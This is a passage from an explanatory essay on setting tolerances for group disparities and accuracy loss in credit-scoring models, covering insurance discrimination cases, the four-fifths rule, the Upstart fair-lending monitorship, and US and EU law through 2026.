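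Insurers then had to offer men and women the same terms in new contracts. Suppose that young men's claims cost an insurer €800 a year on average, young women's cost €500, and there are equally many of each. At a single price of €650, women pay €150 more than their average claims and men pay €150 less. The ban equalises prices by having one group subsidise the other, as *Manhart* did for pensions. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling allowed insurers to keep using facts correlated with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, as long as those facts affect the risk in their own right. The ban on using sex was absolute, but insurers and regulators still had to judge which proxies were legitimate.

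### What a tolerance allows

Absolutists also warn that any tolerated difference will be used as permission to discriminate. The warning is justified where the difference can be removed without any loss. In the earlier case with money for only 1,000 loans, the lender can give 500 to each group, all to people with clean records, with no extra defaults. If the law tolerated an approval ratio of 0.8, a lender that disliked group B could give 556 loans to group A and 444 to group B. The 56 people in group B who lost loans would have been as likely to repay as the people in group A who got them.

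This lender can't defend its gap by arguing that the limit is a matter of degree, because closing the gap would do no harm to weigh against it. That argument justifies leaving a difference only when removing it would sacrifice something that matters, whereas a fixed tolerance allows the same difference whether or not it would. The warning is less persuasive when the lender has shown that a smaller gap would lead to more defaults, because it then has a reason that doesn't depend on the tolerance. The warning still applies to some extent, because the lender produces the estimate of that harm and profits when it is high.

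### Absolute rules for treatment, graded limits for outcomes

One compromise is to ban outright any intent to disadvantage a group and any use of the protected attribute, while judging differences in outcome by degree. American employment law works roughly this way, since an employer can generally use business need to defend a neutral practice but not intentional unequal treatment. European law similarly lets institutions justify indirect discrimination more easily than direct discrimination.

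The ban on intentional discrimination would apply to the lender that gave group B 444 loans out of dislike, if anyone could prove the motive. The compromise also fits the two kinds of complaint, because a person singled out by race has just as strong a complaint when few people are affected, while the harm from a neutral rule grows with the number of people it affects.

But the two parts can conflict. A lender that is not allowed to use group membership can narrow its gap only by giving less weight to payment records.

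| | Defaults, group cutoffs | Defaults, group ignored |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 130 | 130 |
| Half the gap closed | 168 | 244 |
| Whole gap closed | 205 | 358 |

Each step of bias removal loses about three times as much accuracy when the lender ignores group membership. If the lender treats the gap between groups as a matter of degree, it will then tolerate a larger gap, so an absolute ban on using group membership protects individuals in group A but leaves group B at a greater disadvantage.

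The ban can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. When laboratories removed race from the kidney equation, the difference in average error between Black patients and others more than doubled. Including race had made the estimate of each patient's health more accurate. Patients were not competing for scarce places, and an error in either direction harmed the patient. *Manhart* is a poor guide to such cases because its rule concerns burdens. An absolute ban on the attribute is easiest to defend where an institution would use it to charge people more or turn them away, and hardest where it would use it only to serve them better. The critics' objection to treating race as biology would remain, since the error figures don't measure that harm.

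### Constraints that yield to grave costs

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Threshold deontology is a version in which these prohibitions hold unless obeying them would result in grave harm. The threshold is a level of harm, not a score. The standard example is that it would be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but perhaps not to save a million.

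The constraint would require a lender to remove the whole group difference unless doing so caused grave harm. The lender with fine-grained scores can close its whole gap with 22.5 extra defaults, 12.5 of them from closing the last third. If it weighed each step by degree, it might stop at two thirds. Under the constraint it would have to close the whole gap, because 22.5 extra defaults among 1,300 loans are hardly a grave harm.

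When removing all the bias would cause grave harm, the constraint could either vanish or still require removal up to the point where the harm becomes grave. The second makes more sense. Suppose 50 extra defaults count as grave. If the constraint vanished at that point, a lender facing 49 extra defaults would have to close its whole gap, while one facing 51 could leave its gap untouched. Under the second version, the hypothetical lender, whose swaps add half a default each, would make 100 of its 150 swaps and keep a gap of 10 points.

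Alexander has criticised threshold deontology because any level looks arbitrary. Lawlor's point that a line need not be arbitrary answers this criticism only if someone can give a reason for the level. A lender might justify a level by choosing the number of defaults at which it could no longer afford to lend. The invented lender would reach that point early, since 112 swaps would wipe out its net gain of 390. How serious the harm is also depends on whom one counts. Seventy-five extra defaults may be bearable at one lender, but a regulator that applied the same rule to 1,000 similar lenders would cause 75,000.

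Someone can hold this view and still think that some wrongs are worse than others. In a reply to Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, Moore, who has long defended the view, discusses whether blame and culpability come in degrees and, separately, what a moral prohibition forbids. A lender could likewise think that a 3-point gap is a much smaller wrong than a 30-point gap, and that only a grave cost would excuse even the 3-point gap.

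The courts in the two insurance cases treated the rule as absolute but allowed for grave costs when they applied it. In *Manhart*, the Supreme Court struck down the higher contributions but refused to order refunds of past ones, partly because unexpected liabilities on that scale could have endangered pension funds and the retired people who depended on them. In *Test-Achats*, the European court gave insurers 21 months to change their prices.

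## Setting the tolerance

A lender that treats the limit as a matter of degree still has to set one number for the group difference it will leave in place and another for the accuracy it will give up. The table shows four stopping points for the invented lender, which makes 1,300 loans in every case. Net gain is again measured in repaid loans, and each default cancels the gain from six of them.

| Approval ratio | Swaps | Approval rates, A and B | Defaults | Accuracy | Net gain |
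|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0 | 80% and 50% | 130 | 79.5% | 390 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 72% and 58% | 169 | 75.6% | 117 |
| 0.9 | 116 | 68% and 62% | 188 | 73.7% | −16 |
| 1.0 | 150 | 65% and 65% | 205 | 72.0% | −135 |

In this example, the approval ratio determines the accuracy loss and vice versa, so a lender that sets the two limits separately may make promises it can't keep together. Suppose it promises an approval ratio of at least 0.8 and an accuracy loss of no more than two points. A two-point loss allows 40 swaps, which raise the ratio only to 0.71. The lender has to decide beforehand which promise takes priority. It also has to choose whether to measure the loss in accuracy or in net gain. Reaching a ratio of 0.8 lowers accuracy by 3.9 points, which sounds small, but it also lowers the net gain by 70%.

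### The four-fifths rule

The best-known tolerance for a group difference is the four-fifths rule, an approval ratio of 0.8, which comes from hiring rather than lending. In the early 1970s, a committee advising California's Fair Employment Practice Commission wanted a simple way to tell whether a job test screened out too many minority applicants. No theory of fairness produces the 80% figure, which the committee reportedly chose as a compromise between members who preferred 70% and members who preferred 90%. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies put it into their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

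Under the Guidelines, 0.8 is a rule of thumb. Agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, but they may pursue a smaller difference that is statistically and practically significant, and they may overlook a larger one based on very few people. An employer whose ratio is below 0.8 can still keep its test by showing that the job requires it. The rule therefore determines who has to explain a difference, and meeting it does not give an employer a safe harbour.

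The four-fifths rule works badly as a tolerance when the numbers are small. Suppose an unbiased employer has 20 male and 20 female applicants, each with a 50% chance of being hired. About 46% of the time, luck alone will make one sex's hiring rate less than four-fifths of the other's. With large numbers the rule is too lenient. If a lender approves 50% of 100,000 applicants in one group and 42% of 100,000 in another, the ratio is 0.84 and the lender passes, although a difference of 8,000 approvals is too large to be due to luck.

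The rule also has a sharp cutoff. The invented lender's 78th swap lifts its ratio from just under 0.8 to just over it. That swap helps group B no more than the 77th or the 79th, but it is the only one that changes whether the lender meets the rule. The result can also depend on whether the lender compares approvals or refusals. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, but the second group's refusal rate is five times as high.

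A lender can also reach 0.8 without making any more loans to group B. If 219 of the 500 group B applicants with missed payments had never applied, the lender would approve 500 of the remaining 781, or 64%, and its ratio would rise to 0.8. Advertising that reaches only likely borrowers would have this effect. Relman Colfax warns in its 2024 report that a good approval ratio should not reassure a lender whose marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants.

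### What Upstart's monitor tested

Upstart, the lending platform that rescaled its college data, also offers an unusually detailed public record of an attempt to set both numbers for a working predictor. In December 2020 it agreed with the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, and the Student Borrower Protection Center that Relman Colfax would test its predictor as a neutral monitor. Relman Colfax published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

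Relman Colfax followed the three steps of American disparate impact law. The Supreme Court created the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). First the plaintiff has to prove harm to a protected group, then the defendant has to prove a legitimate need, and finally the plaintiff has to prove that there is a less discriminatory alternative. The tolerance for a group difference matters at the first step, and the tolerance for lost accuracy matters at the third.

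For the first step, Relman Colfax required a difference in approval rates too large for chance to explain and an approval ratio below 0.90. The firm chose a stricter threshold than four-fifths so that it would look for alternatives more often. It compared raw approval rates, without adjusting for creditworthiness, because a model can rely on legitimate criteria and still have a less discriminatory alternative. Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90 in both early 2021 and early 2022. Women were also approved at a lower rate than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. The firm said that it often finds such differences in other lenders' models and that they don't by themselves prove a violation.

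The firm used the 0.90 threshold only to decide whether to search for alternatives. An alternative didn't have to reach 0.90 or improve the ratio by any minimum amount, as long as chance couldn't explain the improvement. The tolerance for lost accuracy would then determine how much of the difference remained.

The firm assumed that Upstart could meet the second step, since predicting defaults and early repayments would probably count as a legitimate need. For the third step, the firm trained many versions of the predictor, leaving out different combinations of variables and changing the training settings. It would reject any version that created a significant new disadvantage for another protected group, worsened an existing one, or predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for another group. It also had to reject versions that performed meaningfully worse than the existing model, but the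 two sides never agreed on what counted as meaningfully worse.

### Two tests of "meaningfully worse"

Upstart measures a model by a confidential error score that reflects both defaults and early repayments. To estimate this score, Upstart divides its past loans into slices, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the slice left out, and repeats this for each slice. The average score is only an estimate, because a model does better on some slices than on others.

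Relman Colfax's test passed an alternative model if its average error was within one standard error of the existing model's. The firm calculated that the existing model's average error, measured over five slices, had a standard error of 10 points, so a repeat of the measurement would land within 10 points of the average about 68% of the time. It reasoned that Upstart had implicitly accepted any result in that range by adopting its model.

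Upstart tested both models on the same slices, subtracted one model's error from the other's on each slice, and checked whether chance could explain the average difference. Invented figures show how the two tests can disagree.

| Slice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model's error | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative's error | 484 | 496 | 505 | 514 | 526 | 505 |
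| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7 points, so the alternative's average of 505 is within its range and passes Relman Colfax's test. But the alternative fails Upstart's test because it did worse on every slice, by nearly the same amount each time.

Upstart's method is better at detecting whether one model is worse than another. A slice full of unpredictable borrowers raises both models' errors, and subtracting one error from the other cancels that out. But the method doesn't account for the size of the loss, so with enough data it would reject an alternative that was worse by a hundredth of a point.

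Relman Colfax's method does take size into account, but its yardstick is questionable. A lender that accepts an uncertain result hasn't accepted a predictable loss of the same size, just as someone who buys a share that may rise or fall by 10% hasn't agreed to pay 5% too much for it. The yardstick also depends on how much testing the lender does. The firm calculated that with 15 slices, the range would have been closer to 5 points than 10.

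The firm had better evidence that small differences may not matter. It trained a simplified version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans made in early 2019, and it did better on two of five slices of the later loans. An advantage measured on old data may not last because economic conditions change. The firm acknowledged that the test was limited, because the choice of variables for the alternative drew on data from after 2018 and the loans were only to applicants whom Upstart had approved.

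Upstart's own practice also implied a tolerance. Because updates cost money, it typically didn't replace a model unless the new one improved the error score by at least one point. Relman Colfax argued that a lender can't plausibly call a loss unacceptable if it accepts equal losses elsewhere. By that reasoning, Upstart could hardly have objected to an alternative that was less than a point worse. The argument doesn't cover the 4.8-point loss in Relman Colfax's main proposal.

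### The two alternatives

Most versions either failed to improve the approval ratio or were too inaccurate. The firm concentrated on two, Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | higher | higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
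| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Expected annual return | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |
| Prediction of default alone | about the same | misses more defaulters, wrongly flags fewer repayers |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2. It would not have recommended Model 4, because 15.3 points is outside the 10-point range, but it thought Upstart could have considered adopting that model. The 10-point range corresponds to 68% confidence. At 95%, the more common convention, the range is 20 points and includes Model 4. The firm preferred the narrower range because a court would find it harder to dispute. Model 2 would also have passed under the 5-point range, by 0.2 points. So a technical convention, the confidence level, determined how much of the group difference the firm's recommendation would have left in place.

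The profit figures are more useful for the decision, but they probably exaggerate the loss. To calculate them, the firm had to assume the existing model's forecasts were exactly right, so any model that disagreed looked worse. The firm also found signs that the existing model predicted too many defaults. The costs and benefits would have fallen on different parties, as they do in the lending example. Upstart earns a fee for each accepted loan, so it would have gained directly, while the lenders and investors who supply the money would have earned less. Upstart replied that it depends on their capital and that they are highly sensitive to accuracy.

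A lender could avoid much of this dispute by setting the largest loss it will accept in defaults or profit, then using the direct comparison to check that the actual loss is smaller. Drug trials use the same design to show that a cheaper treatment is not much worse than the standard one. In the invented figures, the true difference is probably between 3.8 and 6.2 points, so a lender would accept the alternative if its tolerance were 8 points and reject it if its tolerance were 3.

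### The impasse

Upstart replaced its predictor before Relman Colfax had finished the analysis, so the firm never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to later versions. Upstart adopted most of the firm's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and the safeguards for other groups, but rejected the test of acceptable accuracy. The two sides still disagreed when the monitorship ended in March 2024.

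Each side could find support in the law because courts and agencies had worded the third step differently. Some courts required an alternative to be "equally effective", a phrase from a 1989 employment case. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) rejected that phrase in 2013 and asked only whether another practice could serve the defendant's interests. The test in the official commentary on the credit regulation was whether the lender could reasonably achieve its need "as well" by other means. Relman Colfax knew of no court that had applied any of these phrases to a comparison of predictive models, and conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

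The firm's strongest argument was that developers tune the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly worse. A lender that accepts no loss on that measure will therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing risks becoming what the firm called "window-dressing". Upstart maintained that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the firm didn't verify this.

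Upstart also developed a new search method, based on adversarial debiasing, to reduce group differences. Citing operational costs, it planned to use this method mainly when the approval ratio fell below 0.80, and generally to use an older method between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart was thus using the four-fifths threshold again, this time to limit its effort. Relman Colfax recommended using the better method whenever the ratio was below 0.90. Upstart also proposed a programme with lower interest rates for applicants from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it or endorse it.

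### Other limits on lost accuracy

Some lenders set a fixed limit in advance. Relman Colfax gives the example of a 5% fall in KS, a common measure of how well a score separates repayers from defaulters. For the invented lender, KS is the share of repayers it approves (81%) minus the share of defaulters it approves (24%), or about 57 points. Some lenders use the same limit as in their routine monitoring. If they would keep using a model after a 5% decline, they also accept a 5% decline to get a smaller group difference.

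A lender could instead allow a loss of one or two points of accuracy, accept any loss within its test's margin of error, or require only that the new model be at least as accurate as last year's. The table applies these limits to the invented lender. The margins of error come from Taufiq and colleagues' cautious formula, and last year's model had an assumed accuracy of 77%.

| Limit on lost accuracy | Swaps | Approval ratio | Defaults |
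|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of KS | 22 | 0.67 | 141 |
| One point | 20 | 0.67 | 140 |
| Two points | 40 | 0.71 | 150 |
| Margin of error, 1,000 test cases | 86 | 0.82 | 173 |
| Margin of error, 10,000 test cases | 28 | 0.68 | 144 |
| No worse than last year's model | 50 | 0.73 | 155 |

Only one of these limits would get the lender to 0.8, and it does so because the test is weak. A lender that uses the margin of error can enlarge its tolerance by testing fewer people. The comparison with last year's model gives group B a share of any improvement, which lenders may find easy to accept, but a lender whose model hasn't improved would owe group B nothing.

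Small losses can also accumulate. If a lender accepts a model two points less accurate each year and measures the next loss from that model, it could lose eight points in four years without exceeding its limit. To prevent this, it can train an unconstrained model on the same data each year and measure the loss against that one.

### Why a formula isn't enough

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition of an acceptable alternative can work. If one did, regulators could use it to end disputes like Upstart's. It might, for example, accept any model that is at least as accurate on the lender's data and has a smaller gap.

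Their proof uses a deliberately absurd rule. Suppose a rejected applicant sues the invented lender. Her expert has the past loans used to build the lender's model, with their outcomes, and a list of everyone who has applied since. The newer applications have no outcomes yet, so the expert measures accuracy on the old data and the approval gap on the new. He then proposes approving everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone on the new list. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no approval gap on the new, but it is useless for lending because it only memorises past outcomes and approves every new applicant.

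A court would reject this rule, but Laufer and colleagues point out that no clear line separates it from ordinary predictors. A flexible neural network can also memorise its training data. Developers normally guard against this by testing on held-back data, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides may have seen all of it. A plaintiff can then nearly always produce some model that appears better on that data.

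They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the original and to have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Judging a projection takes more than measuring accuracy on existing data. For example, if a lender chose a simple model because it had little data, a court should doubt that a complicated model that beats it on the same data will stay more accurate. The definition still tolerates no loss of accuracy, so it wouldn't have settled Upstart's dispute, but it would have moved the argument from measured error to likely future error.

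Suppose a lender picks at random between two models that look equally accurate and equally fair, then learns from later applicants that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues say that data from before the choice should be used to judge whether the lender did wrong, while all the data should be used to decide which model it uses from now on.

Two results from Laufer and colleagues weaken excuses that lenders might offer. One excuse is that different base rates make a gap unavoidable. They calculate how useful a predictor must be before that is true, measuring usefulness in the simplest case as the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved. For the invented lender the threshold is 0.90, and its clean-record policy scores 0.57, so some rule with no gap is at least as useful. But the proof constructs that rule using knowledge of who will repay, and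 a lender with only the payment record can't build it.

The difficulty of the search is a poor excuse too. Finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but finding one that is nearly as good is much easier. In a test on census data, Laufer and colleagues retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random resamples of the data and kept the version with the smallest gap. This shrank the gap on new data with no loss of usefulness. A lender can do that much searching, so "we found nothing" is a weak defence if it trained only one model.

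### American law at the end of 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned the three-step test. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and set a policy of eliminating such liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Lawsuits over the rule followed in October 2026.

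In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued two opinions. In the first, it concluded that the EEOC's 1978 Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law, according to Felhaber's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* (2026). In the second, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits only intentional discrimination.

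The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, then announced that it would no longer bring any disparate-impact claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods. The FTC mainly objects that businesses can reliably protect themselves from such claims only by balancing outcomes by race, which it considers discrimination. Upstart's case partly answers this objection, because the monitor never asked for equal approval rates and stopped where accuracy would suffer too much. But the monitor did choose among models by their effect on Black applicants, and someone who thinks any race-conscious choice is discriminatory would object to that too.

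Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that workers can still sue over disparate impact, because the Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the employment statute or bind the courts. Mortgage lenders also remain exposed under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, and HUD can't undo that by repealing its rule. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, adds that the federal retreat doesn't override state law. Massachusetts relied on both state and federal law when it challenged Earnest's college variable. A tolerance that is legally safe for a national lender's personal loans may therefore be unsafe for its mortgages, or for the same loans in another state.

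In a second federal initiative, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on July 1, 2026, under which a company that secretly steers an AI system away from accuracy may be deceiving its customers, even if it does so to comply with state law (PPC Land, *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*, 2026). Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception. The FTC's example is a company that trains its model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts while advertising the model as accurate. A company could avoid the problem by prominently disclosing its other objectives.

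The proposal seems aimed mainly at chatbots, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) warns lenders and their suppliers to consider whether the FTC could describe their bias corrections as suppressing accuracy. The most likely target would be a supplier that tells banks its credit model is the most accurate available without disclosing that it gave up four points of accuracy to narrow a gap.

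The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the plan. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. That premise is wrong as a general claim. In Blum and Stangl's setting, the fairer rule scores five points worse on the biased records but fifteen points better on the truth, and a developer who adopted it could look just like the company in the FTC's example. Critics would also be wrong to deny that debiasing can reduce accuracy, since the invented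 lender loses 7.5 points even though its records are sound.

The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

The FTC's main example of a state law that could force such steering is Colorado's. The state's original AI statute imposed broad duties to avoid outputs that could produce a disparate impact, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). xAI sued in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily barred enforcement. In May, Colorado replaced the statute with one that centres on disclosure and consumer rights in automated decisions. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of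 up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC says the new law raises many of the same concerns. The agency argues that the federal ban on deception overrides conflicting state requirements, but PPC Land notes that no court has ruled on this theory.

### The European approach

European Union law sets no fixed ratio. Under its 2000 directive on racial equality, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The closest thing to a numerical threshold comes from *Seymour-Smith* (1999), a sex discrimination case about a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would have triggered a search at Upstart. The European Court of Justice doubted that this difference was considerable,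 but added that a smaller gap could count if it lasted a long time.

Systems that score people's creditworthiness are high-risk under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act requires their developers to examine the data for bias, take measures against it, and state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but it leaves them to set the tolerance.

### Recording and reviewing the choice

Neither the law nor statistics supplies the numbers, so a lender should record how it chose them. In response to the FTC's proposal, the law firm Steptoe advises companies to document competing objectives and steering decisions. Such a record can help an opponent in court, but a lender without one can't show that it had a reason for the gap it left.

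1. Write down the decision the predictor serves, the outcome it forecasts, the information the lender treats as legitimate, and what an audit of the recorded outcomes found.
2. Choose the group difference to measure, the ratio that triggers a search, and the ratio the lender aims to reach.
3. Before comparing models, set the largest acceptable loss in defaults and money as well as accuracy, and say who would bear it and which limit gives way if the two conflict.
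4. Search several kinds of model, and keep an unconstrained one for comparison.
5. Test the chosen model on new applicants, and report each group's approval and error rates so that levelling down is visible.
6. Record the rejected options and the reasons, and have someone who doesn't profit from the loans check them.
7. Tell the people who rely on the predictor what it gives up, and set a date for review. Reopen the decision sooner if the model, the applicants, the money available, the data or the law changes.

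The invented lender might record that it chose a ratio of 0.8, with 39 extra defaults and a net gain of 117, and rejected 0.9 because it would lose money. If it later obtained the bank statements described earlier, each swap would add 0.2 defaults instead of 0.5. Exact parity would then yield a net gain of 180 before the cost of collecting the statements, and the lender's recorded reason for stopping at 0.8 would no longer hold.
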